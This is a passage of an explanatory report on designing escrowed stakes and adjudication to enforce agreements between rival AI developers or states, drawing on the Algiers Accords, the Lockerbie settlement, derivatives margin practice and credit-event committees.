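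Losing chips also slows a cheater down, while losing cash may not. But the owner might train a forbidden model on the chips and copy it home before the host could react, so inspectors would have to monitor these chips like any others. The host would also have physical access to the machines running the owner's models. Chips lose value as better ones appear. If their price fell by 30% a year, the stake would lose about two-thirds of its value in three years.

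| What to post | Why losing it might deter cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds | Both sides agree on the value | Low returns, and a sum that may look small after rapid growth |
| The developer's own shares | Their price rises if cheating makes the company more valuable | The price may collapse when the breach becomes public |
| Chips housed abroad | The owner loses computing power as well as money | Aging, and the host's access to the machines |
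| Access to a market or to chip supplies | The cheat loses future business | The side granting access may withdraw it for unrelated reasons |

The economist Oliver Williamson studied a similar choice in commerce in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that builds equipment to serve one customer will lose money if that customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by giving it a "hostage", something valuable that the customer forfeits by canceling. But a supplier that wants to keep the hostage has a reason to provoke a cancellation. The safest hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the giver and little to the receiver. Williamson illustrates this with a king who cherishes two daughters equally and would do better to offer the ugly one as a hostage.

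Cash is a poor hostage by this standard because everyone wants it. Chips are better if the host has to destroy them instead of keeping them. Founders could also stake voting control of their company. They may value it highly, but it would be no use to a rival if it passed to a neutral trustee. Losing it would also hurt the people who decided to cheat, whereas a cash forfeit falls mostly on shareholders. Voting control is hard to value in dollars, though, so the parties could not easily tell whether it satisfied the formula.

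### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981, Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage and the United States had frozen billions of dollars in Iranian assets. Neither government trusted the other to act first. With Algeria as intermediary, they agreed on an exchange through escrow, set out in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981):

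1. The United States transferred Iranian cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion to an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the assets had arrived, Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
3. Once Algeria certified that all 52 had left safely, its central bank would release the assets.

Of this total, $3.667 billion went to repay bank loans to Iran, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts, and the remaining amount, about $2.87 billion, went to Iran.

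Until Algeria certified the hostages' departure, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, which would return the assets to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and the hostages left within those 72 hours, Iran would still be paid, so Washington couldn't cancel the deal while they were on their way out.

This exchange depended on a single event that Algeria could easily observe. A second account, called the security account, is closer to a long-term commitment. The United States agreed to end its citizens' and companies' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. In return, Iran left money in the security account to pay the tribunal's awards. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three.

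The account started with $1 billion. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it promptly to that level, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it. Iran would then receive whatever was left. A Dutch bank held the money, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. The treaty text in the Dutch government's Tractatenblad (1981) provides for immunity from the jurisdiction of the states involved. An AI escrow would need similar protection, because a creditor with an unrelated claim might otherwise persuade a local court to freeze the stake.

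Iran topped up the account for many years. But on November 5, 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to about $254 million, and Iran did not restore it. The United States brought a case in September 1993. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal issued *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) more than seven years later.

Iran argued that the account already held more than enough, because only two private claims remained, for at most $62 million before interest. It also cited lower oil prices and its long war with Iraq. The tribunal replied that the governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid the claims, but had chosen a fixed minimum, and that the war was already under way when they signed. It found that Iran had been in breach since 1992.

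Yet the tribunal declined to order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply with the ruling. It also rejected a request by the United States to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the account was full again.

Iran's initial deposit served its purpose. Iran argued, apparently without contradiction, that the account had paid every award in full. But Iran had staked nothing on its promise to add more money, and it stopped keeping that promise once it thought further deposits were unnecessary. An AI agreement should therefore require the whole stake at signing, or let the escrow holder draw automatically on other assets the holder already controls. It would also help to include the clause that the United States requested but did not get, which would let a party divert whatever it owes a defaulter into escrow without waiting for the defaulter to act.

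Iran's complaint about the fixed minimum was reasonable for an account that secured debts, because such an account needs less money as the debts are paid off. A stake meant to prevent cheating should instead rise and fall with the gain from cheating, which may be greatest near the end of an agreement.

### The Lockerbie payments

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United Nations later imposed sanctions on Libya, whose agents were accused of planting the bomb. In October 2002, Libya's representatives and the victims' families agreed on up to $10 million for each victim, in three payments that depended on the end of sanctions. Schwartz, a State Department lawyer who took part in the negotiations with Libya, describes the settlement in *Dealing with a "Rogue State"*.

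| Condition | Payment per victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | Libya paid after the UN lifted them in September 2003 |
| The United States lifts its economic sanctions | $4 million | Libya paid after the United States lifted them in September 2004 |
| The United States stops listing Libya as a state sponsor of terrorism | $2 million | The United States ended the listing in June 2006, after Libya had withdrawn the money |

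Libya put the full $2.7 billion into escrow at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland in August 2003, before the UN lifted sanctions. This let the families see that the money was there, while Libya would pay most of it only if its relations with the United States improved.

The weakness was that the last two conditions depended on the US government, which had not negotiated the settlement and was surprised by its terms. The government told the families that the payments would not affect its decisions about sanctions.

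The escrow also had a deadline. According to Schwartz, Libya seems to have thought the deadline would lead the families to press Washington to lift the sanctions in time. The families seem to have thought it would make Libya hurry to satisfy Washington, because once the deadline passed, they would have no financial reason to support lifting the sanctions and might become powerful opponents.

The deadline came before the United States was ready. According to Blanchard's report for Congress, *Libya* (2008), Libya extended it twice, and lawyers and American negotiators secured a third extension, to April 30, 2005. Libya withdrew the last installment, about $500 million, before that date, in February 2005 according to Good Morning America.

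When the United States announced in 2006 that it would take Libya off the list, the families had no escrow to collect from. VOA reported that a State Department spokesman called the payment a matter between Libya and the families' lawyers but urged Libya to extend the escrow. Two years later, the families had received $8 million each and Libya was still withholding the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya*. The U.S. Department of Justice records that in August 2008 the two governments agreed on a lump sum of $1.5 billion to settle all American claims over Libyan terrorism committed before June 30, 2006. Blanchard cites press reports that the deal would cover the last Lockerbie payment.

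Paying in stages worked as long as governments acted before the deadline, and the families collected 80% of the settlement this way. Rival states could exchange concessions the same way, for example by releasing part of a stake each time the other side eases an agreed export control. But the government that controls the export rules would have to be a party to the agreement, and the escrow holder should need both sides' consent or a judge's order before returning anything early.

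### When to return the stake

The escrow holder should keep a developer's stake after its duty ends for at least as long as inspectors might take to discover a breach, and for longer if a case is still open. If detection can take two years, a developer that got its stake back on the day its duty ended could cheat in the final year and recover the money before anyone noticed.

Returning a fixed share of the stake each year also weakens the agreement. Suppose the holder returns a fifth of the $41.7 billion after the first year. With the same chances of detection and forfeiture, the remaining $33.3 billion would deter cheating only if the gain from it were $16 billion or less. Early returns make sense if something has reduced the gain from cheating, such as better inspections or a rival that has caught up.

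Patell and Guest suggest holding the stake until a set time after AI reaches an agreed level of capability. The weaker side could use that time to negotiate or to develop its own AI. The agreement should name in advance who certifies that the condition has been met, as the Algiers Accords did, and state what happens if no one certifies it. In the Lockerbie settlement, delay favored Libya, which had posted the money. In an AI agreement, the money should stay in escrow until the judge has ruled.

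### Who should receive a forfeited stake

Paying a forfeited stake to the injured rival would compensate it and may also make the stake more effective. If two developers care mainly about the gap between them, moving $20.8 billion from one to the other changes that gap by $41.7 billion, so half the usual stake might be enough.

But it would also reward false accusations. Suppose a false accusation has a 2% chance of succeeding and costs the accuser $50 million in legal fees and staff time. With a stake of $41.7 billion, the accuser expects to receive $833 million, nearly 17 times what it spends. An honest developer could face repeated accusations that are unlikely to succeed but still worth making.

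One solution is to limit the rival's share of the stake. In this example, a cap of 6%, or $2.5 billion, would make false accusations unprofitable. Another is to make the accuser post a deposit that it loses if the judge rejects the complaint. If the rival could still win the whole stake, the deposit would have to be about $800 million. A deposit that large would do little to discourage an accuser with strong evidence, but it might deter one with a well-founded suspicion and only a moderate chance of proving it.

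Sending the rest of the money to a neutral recipient seems better than requiring a very large deposit. The recipient shouldn't be the judge or the escrow agent, who would profit from a conviction. It also shouldn't be a cause the developer would have supported anyway, since losing the money would then hurt the developer less. Bettors on Long Bets already name charities in advance, and AI developers could do the same.

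Even so, a company gains when its competitor loses $41.7 billion, wherever the money goes. Patell and Guest raise a similar concern about automatic penalties: the larger the penalty, the more certain a party will want to be that its adversary can't fake the trigger. A party should therefore lose its stake only on evidence that the inspectors gather themselves.

### Why a developer would sign

A developer might refuse to post a stake and race ahead while its rivals hold back. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy the most successful strategies.

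The developers meet in pairs and race toward a large prize. Safe development costs more and proceeds at a speed of 1. Unsafe development proceeds at 1.5 but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. At these speeds, the model's outcome depends on the size of that risk. If it is below 33%, the developers are better off racing unsafely. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone were safe, but they race anyway because they copy whoever is succeeding. Above 78%, they choose safety without outside pressure.

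Han and colleagues then let developers promise to act safely, with a penalty for breaking the promise. A developer that has promised acts safely only if its opponent has promised too, and otherwise it races. Refusing to promise therefore doesn't give a developer a slow opponent to exploit. The penalty applies only to developers that promise and then cheat, not to those that openly refuse.

When the risk was moderate, this arrangement produced more safe development than punishing every unsafe developer, at least when punishment was costly for the punisher. When the risk was low, it left developers free to race, whereas punishing every unsafe developer could hold them back. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. But if the penalty was weak compared with what it cost the punisher, some developers kept making promises and breaking them.

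The penalty in the model is a loss of speed, which resembles seizing chips more than seizing cash. In the main results, the penalty cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. When an institution cut the cheat's speed only to 1, the improvement in the middle range was smaller. The model assumes that every cheat is caught, so a real penalty would have to be larger.

Its treatment of risk is harder to accept, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk, not the public. The model would therefore favor racing even at a 30% chance of disaster. If an accident could kill people outside the industry, leaving non-signers free to race would be much harder to defend, and a statute that covered them too would be better than a voluntary pledge.

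Developers that do sign can still handle refusals the way the model does. Their agreement could take effect only once every named party has posted its stake, with all stakes returned if any party misses a fixed deadline. No developer would then have to lock up $41.7 billion and hold back while a named rival raced ahead.

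## Managing counterparty risk as the stakes grow

A stake large enough to deter cheating when a developer posts it may be too small a year later. Banks have a similar problem with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a metal. Two banks may agree to exchange payments for ten years. In that time either could fail, and the sum at risk could grow from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks limit this risk by rarely letting the unsecured amount build up for more than a few days.

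### The contract and the daily payments

Firms that trade derivatives privately usually first sign the ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract from the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). According to ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019), the agreement governs the whole relationship, while a separate confirmation records the economic terms of each trade. The firms agree once on what counts as a default and can then add trades without renegotiating that definition. Rival developers could likewise sign one master agreement on stakes, evidence and default, then add promises on compute or evaluations as each becomes verifiable.

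The firms then exchange two kinds of margin, collateral they top up or return as the size of an obligation changes. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. Suppose Bank A and Bank B sign a ten-year contract that is worth nothing to either at first. By Monday evening interest rates have moved and the contract is worth $3 million to A, so B transfers $3 million. On Tuesday its value to A falls to $1 million, and A returns $2 million. If B failed that night, A would already hold the $1 million it needed to buy a replacement contract. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, note that full variation margin in effect keeps resetting the contract's value to zero.

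Initial margin covers what A could lose between B's last payment and the day A replaces the contract. For trades that don't go through a clearing house, the Basel Committee's *Margin requirements* (2019), an international standard for regulators, calls for enough to cover 99% of ten-day moves in the contract's value. If daily moves have a standard deviation of $1 million, are independent and follow a bell curve, the ten-day standard deviation is √10 times as large, or $3.16 million. Covering 99% of cases takes 2.33 times that, or $7.4 million. Real calculations use past prices and must include a period of financial stress.

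The margin standard for non-centrally cleared derivatives lets firms leave up to €50 million of initial margin uncollected, but the allowance covers a whole corporate group. A firm that needs €100 million from each of three companies in the same group must collect €250 million in total, so the group can't multiply its allowance by creating more companies. A compute limit likewise needs to cover a developer and its subsidiaries together. A review of the standard in the Basel Committee's *Global standard-setting bodies publish assessment of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) found no material problems and proposed no changes.

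Margin turns a ten-year promise into a series of ten-day promises. This works for financial contracts because one party can buy a replacement for the other's promise, but a developer can't buy a replacement for a rival's restraint. If the rival stops paying, the developer has to restart its own work, so the initial margin in an AI agreement would have to cover months instead of ten days.

### A stake that has to grow

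In the earlier example, a developer needed a stake of about $41.7 billion to offset a $20 billion gain from cheating, because it had only a 48% chance of losing the stake. Suppose the gain grows 2.5-fold a year and that chance stays the same. After t years the required stake is $41.7 billion × 2.5ᵗ. The last two columns compare this stake with the revenue of a developer that now earns $70 billion a year.

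| Years from signing | Gain from cheating | Required stake | Stake in months of revenue, if revenue doubles each year | The same, if revenue grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $42 billion | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | $50 billion | $104 billion | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | $125 billion | $260 billion | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | $313 billion | $651 billion | 14 | 33 |

If a developer can post at most $M billion, the stake stays large enough for ln(M/41.7)/ln 2.5 years. That is about 11 months for a limit of $100 billion, about 20 months for $200 billion, and three and a half years for $1 trillion. Each doubling of the limit adds only nine months. If the gain grew by half each year instead, each doubling would add about 20 months.

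Money alone can therefore secure a commitment for perhaps one or two years at the faster rate. Using better inspections to raise the chance of detection to 90%, and raising the chance of forfeiture after detection to 95%, would cut the stake required after two years from $260 billion to $146 billion, but growth in the gain would cancel this one-time reduction in less than eight months. For a longer commitment, the parties need either to slow the growth of the gain itself, for example with a compute limit that keeps any lead small, or to renew the commitment with a new stake every year or so.

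How often the developer tops up its stake matters too. If it paid once a year, the stake would be $62.5 billion short just before the first payment. Quarterly payments would start at $10.7 billion and reach $21.3 billion by the end of the year. The developer also needs to post extra collateral at the start, as banks do with initial margin. If rivals need three months to respond to a missed payment, the gain can grow for six months after the last payment they received. The stake at signing should then be $41.7 billion × √2.5, or about $66 billion.

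That figure allows only for expected growth, but a bank would insist on covering bad cases too. If the gain might jump fivefold in those six months, the opening stake would have to be $208 billion. Banks can estimate bad cases from years of daily prices, but there is no such record for the gain from breaking an AI agreement, and the parties would argue over every estimate. Under the Basel standard, firms must agree on the method of calculation before they trade. For an AI agreement, the simplest method may be a minimum balance that rises on fixed dates. The minimum will sometimes be too high or too low, but nobody can dispute whether a payment is due.

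### What happens after a default

The Master Agreement lists eight events of default, including missing a payment, making certain false statements, going bankrupt, and merging into a company that doesn't take on the contract. It has separate rules for events that are nobody's fault, such as a new law that makes payment illegal. An AI agreement needs the same distinction, because a developer shouldn't lose its stake if a court rules that antitrust law forbids the pact.

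Some failures become defaults only after a grace period. In ISDA's example, a bank misses a payment on Monday and receives notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a holiday, so the bank has until the end of Thursday to pay. A developer that misses the deadline for a compute log could similarly have a few days to file it. A grace period makes no sense for a training run above the limit, since the developer can't undo what it has learned.

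Another event, cross-default, lets a firm act when its counterparty breaks a promise to someone else. In ISDA's example, Bank B fails to repay loans of $6 million and $5 million from two other banks. Bank A has lost nothing, but the total exceeds the $10 million threshold in its agreement with B, so A may end their contracts. The threshold prevents A from ending them over a trivial missed payment.

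Cross-default, in which breaking one promise forfeits the stakes on all of them, works best between promises that a party has to break in different places. Suppose a developer makes three promises, stakes $14 billion on each, and would gain $10 billion by breaking any one of them. If each stake is forfeited separately, with a 48% chance of forfeiture, breaking one promise costs $6.7 billion on average, so cheating pays. Under cross-default, the expected loss rises to $20.2 billion, and breaking one promise no longer pays. But the developer might then break all three, for a gain of $30 billion. If inspectors had an independent 48% chance of proving each breach, they would prove at least one 86% of the time, and the expected loss of $36.1 billion would still deter the developer. If a single secret data center broke all three promises, the inspectors' chance of proving a breach would stay at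 48%, and the expected loss of $20.2 billion would be less than the gain.

When a bank defaults, its counterparty may end all the contracts between them and combine their values into one sum, which is called close-out netting. Suppose B goes bankrupt when one of its contracts with A is worth $80 million to A and another is worth $60 million to B, and B's creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar.

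| | A pays B | A claims from B | A recovers | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without netting | $60 million | $80 million | $32 million | $48 million |
| With netting | Nothing | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |

If A already held $20 million of margin, it would lose nothing. ISDA's *The Importance of Close-Out Netting* estimates that close-out netting reduces exposure across the private derivatives market by more than 85%.

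Rival states could also net what they owe each other. If the United States owed China a $10 billion staged payment and China had forfeited $15 billion, the escrow holder could settle both with a single transfer of $5 billion to the United States. The United States sought a similar arrangement in the dispute over Iran's security account.

Ending the contracts limits a bank's losses, but it is a more doubtful remedy for AI because ending a pause frees everyone to race. The ISDA Master Agreement generally allows the injured firm to terminate but does not require it to, and ISDA notes that a firm may prefer to wait if termination would leave it owing money. An AI agreement could go further and let the injured party collect the forfeited stake while the duty to pause continues.

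### Clearing houses and a shared guarantee fund

Many derivatives go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and, as the RBA's *Skin in the Game* (2015) explains, makes good on what each owes the other. If a member defaults, the clearing house draws on a series of funds, which McPartland and Lewis (2017), in *The Goldilocks Problem*, call the default waterfall. Ghamami (2024) gives the usual order:

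1. The defaulting member's initial margin.
2. The defaulting member's own contribution to a shared default fund.
3. Some of the clearing house's own capital.
4. The other members' contributions to the default fund.

A defaulting member's money covers the losses first. The clearing house then risks its own money before the other members', which gives it a reason to set margins carefully. If all these funds run out, ISDA has proposed reducing the variation margin gains of members whose trades made money.

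The Bank for International Settlements compares two defaults in *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house closed $9 trillion of Lehman's interest rate contracts using about a third of the margin it held. In September 2018 a single Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, missed a margin call on electricity contracts at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house. Selling the position left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. The clearing house paid the first €7 million, and the other members' fund paid the rest, about two thirds of the €166 million it held. Das points out in *10 years of Lehman* that the members then had to rebuild the fund.

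Lehman's contracts were varied and belonged to a huge market, while Aas held a large, one-sided position in a small one. The clearing house had also halved part of the margin it required from Aas, assuming that German and Nordic electricity prices would keep moving together. Frontier AI looks more like the Nordic electricity market because it has only a handful of developers, and one technical advance could affect them all at once.

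A shared guarantee fund has a deeper problem in an AI agreement, because the members covering a loss from cheating would also be its victims. When Aas defaulted, the fund spread one loss among members that had mostly not been trading with him. If one of six developers secretly races ahead, it harms all five others. If each of the six had put in $5 billion, $25 billion of the $30 billion available to compensate the victims would be their own money, and a larger fund would do little more to deter the cheat. The fund would be more useful for honest failures, such as covering a top-up for a few months while a developer in financial trouble finds a new owner.

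### Collateral that fails when it is needed

Banks worry about wrong-way risk, which arises when collateral loses value, or ceases to matter, just as a default becomes likely. Under the Basel standard, firms should therefore not accept a counterparty's own securities as collateral, because a bank's shares, for example, would lose value as the bank failed.

A developer's shares have the same defect. Suppose a developer posts $41.7 billion of its own stock, and the price falls 60% when inspectors announce a breach. The forfeited shares are then worth $16.7 billion. At a 48% chance of forfeiture, the expected loss from the stake is $8 billion, well below the $20 billion gain. The fall would also hurt the company's other shareholders, which might help deter cheating, but the fall would have that effect whether or not the company had posted a stake.

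Banks apply a haircut to collateral whose price may fall, counting only part of its market value. The Basel schedule takes nothing off cash in the same currency, 4% off high-quality government bonds with more than five years to run, and 15% off gold or shares in major indexes. To meet a $41.7 billion requirement, a developer would need to post $49 billion of gold, or $104 billion of its own shares at a 60% haircut. The 60% would still be a guess about how far the share price might fall.

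The rule against accepting a counterparty's own securities as collateral also casts doubt on government bonds posted by the government that issued them. The United States, for example, could refuse to honor its bonds in the same crisis that led it to break the agreement, so gold held in a neutral country would be safer.

Haircuts don't help when collateral keeps its price but stops mattering to its owner, as even gold might to a state close to a decisive lead in AI. Such a lead is also the strongest reason to cheat, so the threat of losing money deters cheating least in the case rivals fear most.

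### AIG and the danger of sudden margin calls

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, had sold protection against losses on bonds, many of them backed by mortgages. Most of these contracts did not require full variation margin. According to McDonald and Paulson, AIG typically had to pay only once the insured assets had fallen in value by more than a threshold, which often depended on its own credit rating. In its contracts with Goldman Sachs, for example, the threshold was 4% while AIG kept a rating in the AA range.

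These terms let AIG build up losses without paying for them, which amounted to borrowing from its counterparties. They also made much of that debt due at once if AIG was downgraded. By Friday, September 12, 2008, counterparties had demanded $23.4 billion and AIG had paid $18.9 billion. On Monday all three main rating agencies downgraded it. Demands rose to $32.0 billion that day, and AIG's shortfall grew from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion. ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* records that Standard & Poor's downgraded AIG partly because it was less able to meet further collateral demands. Doubts about AIG's ability to pay had therefore led to larger demands.

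The FCIC's *September 2008*, from the official US inquiry into the crisis, reports that a group of banks declined to lend AIG the money it needed after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion that Tuesday, and the government support available to it eventually reached $182.3 billion. Real losses, as well as margin calls, ruined the company. McDonald and Paulson find that many of the mortgage investments lost money, and that AIG lost more than $30 billion on the contracts and at least $21 billion in a separate securities-lending business.

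In an AI agreement, a sudden margin call could cause the breach it was meant to prevent. Suppose the required stake rises by $60 billion when a developer's model passes a certain evaluation. A developer that can't raise the money is in default even though it has kept its promise to pause. If it expects to lose its existing stake anyway, it has little left to lose by racing. The Basel standard discourages large calls from such "cliff-edge" triggers and recommends building up margin gradually, which is another reason to prefer top-ups on fixed dates. A developer that can't pay should have another way to comply, such as handing some of its chips to the escrow holder until it can.

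### The cancelled nickel trades

A central body can also protect the system by changing who wins. The price of nickel for delivery in three months more than tripled on the London Metal Exchange between Friday, March 4, and Tuesday, March 8, 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, margin calls reached a record $3.5 billion that Friday, and the call on Monday morning was for $5.1 billion. Early on Tuesday, junior staff in Hong Kong switched off the automatic limits on price moves without telling senior managers. The price doubled from Monday's close to $101,365 a ton, then fell to about $80,000.

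At that price, the next margin calls would have been about $20 billion, and several members would probably have defaulted. The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* puts the cancelled trades at $12 billion. Elliott and Jane Street, two firms on the winning side, said the decision had cost them about $456 million and $15 million respectively, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*.

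They sued and lost. The Court of Appeal held in 2024 that Elliott's rights under its trades had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them (Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*). The exchange is also immune by statute from most damages claims over its work as a regulator (Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024)). The FCA later fined it £9.2 million for inadequate controls. The exchange had been unable to see the large private positions that contributed most to the price rise, and it now requires members to report such positions weekly.

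Cancelling the trades may well have prevented a worse crisis, but the exchange had a conflict of interest because the clearing house that would have had to deal with the defaults belongs to the same group. The body in charge of an AI agreement could face similar pressure. Taking $260 billion from a leading developer might bankrupt it and shake the stock market, and taking it from a state might start a wider conflict. If fear of these consequences cut the chance of forfeiture after detection from 80% to 40%, the required stake after two years would double to $521 billion, which would increase that fear. The agreement could reduce this pressure by dividing the stake into smaller forfeits for successive breaches. It could also let the central body delay a payment for a fixed number of days, but not cancel it.

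### What rival states do not have above them

Derivatives contracts depend on institutions that their users rarely need to think about. In a bankruptcy, most creditors have to wait for a court, but exemptions let derivatives counterparties end their contracts and take their collateral immediately. ISDA (2010) treats these "safe harbors" as legal prerequisites for netting, and Motani (2021) calls enforceable netting the most important legal requirement for safe derivatives markets. Trade associations can also supply specialist judges, such as ISDA's Determinations Committees, but courts have to enforce their rulings. When AIG ran out of private lenders, a central bank lent it money.

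Two developers in the same country could use most of these arrangements if their agreement was lawful. But rival states have no court, bankruptcy law or central bank above them, and the Basel margin rules exempt governments and central banks. Clearing houses can fail even with legal support. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three failures in the previous 50 years. All three clearing houses handled long-dated contracts and failed after members did not meet margin calls.

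Iran's security account shows that a minimum balance between hostile states can go unmet for years. Iran still paid nothing after the tribunal's ruling in 2000, so the United States brought a second case. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal this time formally requested that Iran refill the account, but acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions. It also refused to make Iran's own claims wait until Iran paid. Iran promised to add money only if an award required it. By then Iran had been in breach for almost 12 years, whereas Nasdaq had declared Aas in default the morning after he missed his margin call.

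Rival states therefore shouldn't rely on top-ups that only a judge could demand. Posting the whole stake at signing would avoid this, but a two-year commitment would then need $260 billion on the first day. Alternatively, each side could withhold something the other wants until the other's top-up arrives. For example, the United States could approve the next shipment of chips only after receiving China's quarterly payment. The shipments would have to be worth more to China than the top-ups cost it, but small enough that the United States could tolerate losing them if China stopped paying.

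## Deciding whether a promise was broken

An escrow holder can't release a forfeited stake until somebody has ruled that a party broke its promise. Reaching that ruling takes three jobs. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors suspect one data center:

1. Finding the facts. Did the developer run jobs of 7 × 10²³ FLOP there in both March and May?
2. Applying the rule. Do the two jobs count as one run, which would exceed the limit?
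3. Ordering the penalty. How much of its stake does the developer lose, and when?

If one body does all three jobs, each can distort the others. An inspector who knows that a finding will cost a developer $41.7 billion may hesitate to report the meter readings.

Nuclear inspections separate establishing the facts, ruling on a breach and imposing penalties, and Iran's case shows how long each can take. IAEA inspectors reported in November 2003, after several months of visits, that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. The agency's 35-government board took until September 2005 to find Iran in breach, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Some of that delay was deliberate, because European governments were negotiating with Iran. A three-year delay before penalties would be too long for an AI agreement with a breakout time of ten months.

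### Five kinds of judge

| Who decides | Speed | Likely bias | Acceptance by the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical agency, such as the IAEA | Days to months, if it already has access | Toward whoever funds it or lets it in | Good on measurements, weaker on what the rule means |
| Arbitral panel, such as the Iran-US Claims Tribunal | Months to years | Members may favor the side that chose them | Fairly good, since the loser helped choose the panel |
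| Committee of the parties, such as New START's complaints forum | Fast if they agree, endless if they don't | Each member votes for its own interest | Good, but only because a loser with a veto can prevent the ruling |
| Political body, such as the UN Security Council | Days, or never | Toward powerful members and their allies | Poor, unless the loser is too weak to resist |
| Automatic rule, such as a minimum balance | Immediate | None in the rule itself, though a party may rig the trigger | Good while nobody disputes the reading |

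A technical agency is the best body to establish the facts. It can act quickly if its inspectors are already on site, and each side can check its instruments. An arbitral panel has no inspectors and has to wait for evidence. A committee of the parties would have rivals reading each other's training records. Members of a political body may vote on facts according to their alliances, and the Soviet veto made a complaint about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak pointless. A meter with an automatic alarm is the fastest option, but it detects only what its designers expected.

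Whether jobs in March and May form one run is a question of interpretation, which suits a small arbitral panel. The agency would be quicker, but it needs the developer's cooperation for next month's visit, so it may be tempted to read the rule generously. The losing side could also reject an agency's interpretation more easily than its measurements. A committee of the parties can decide the question if outsiders take over when it deadlocks. A political body would probably interpret the rule differently for friends and enemies, and an automatic rule works only if the definition leaves nothing to interpret.

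An automatic rule looks best for setting the penalty. The agreement can fix the forfeit for each type of breach, so that the escrow holder pays as soon as it receives the panel's ruling and nobody can decide that the sum is too large to collect. A panel with discretion over the amount would be slower and would face pressure not to collect a large sum, and a committee of the parties would give the accused a chance to bargain. If an inspection agency imposed fines, its inspectors might be less welcome. Some penalties, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips, still need a political body because only governments can impose them.

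### How derivatives firms rule on defaults

In a credit default swap, which works much like insurance, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. Since 2009, regional panels called Determinations Committees have decided for the whole market whether a default or similar "credit event" has occurred. They began after Lehman's collapse, when Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, demanded an overhaul. The NZ Herald reports that executives of the largest dealers and investment firms met at Goldman Sachs's headquarters and agreed that the industry would judge itself.

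Each committee has 15 voting firms, of which ten are dealers and five are investors, according to ISDA, the non-voting secretary. A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs an 80% majority, or 12 of the 15 votes (ISDA 2012). The ten dealers therefore need two more votes to pass a ruling, and any four firms can block one. A blocked question goes to three outside reviewers, but this happened only twice in the first six years.

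The committees name the possible reviewers before any dispute arises. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) has six people for the Americas and four senior barristers for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The procedure is still in use. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports that an outside panel ruled on December 15, 2025.

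One objection is that the voters trade the contracts they rule on. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* lists the firms in one 2020 vote, including Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Citadel and Elliott, the hedge fund that later sued over the nickel trades. A firm that would collect $60 million if a borrower defaulted has an interest in finding that it did. The supermajority requirement limits this problem. Repeated dealing probably does too, because a bank that buys protection on one company sells it on another and so gains from consistent rulings.

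ISDA commissioned an outside review of the committees but asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any past decision (ISDA, 2024). Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) found that most firms supported changes to reduce conflicts of interest. ISDA's *DC Governance Committee Charter Public Consultation* proposes a separate committee that could amend the rules but would not decide cases. This would stop a firm from rewriting a rule while it votes on a dispute about that rule.

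Six AI developers could copy this structure. An 80% majority would need five votes, so an accused developer and one ally could block a ruling. Excluding the accused would leave five voters, all of which might gain from weakening a competitor. Either way, the outside reviewers would have to decide disputes far more often than twice in six years. A committee would be even less useful to two rival states, because either one could deadlock it. Their agreement should send disputes straight to the reviewers.

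### The Hovnanian default

A good judge does not help much if a party can manufacture the event that the judge has to recognize. In 2018, GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, arranged for the American homebuilder Hovnanian to default on purpose:

1. GSO bought credit default swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted, covering more than $300 million of debt according to IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults*.
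2. It offered Hovnanian a loan on terms well below market rates.
3. In return, Hovnanian had one of its own affiliates buy $26 million of its existing notes.
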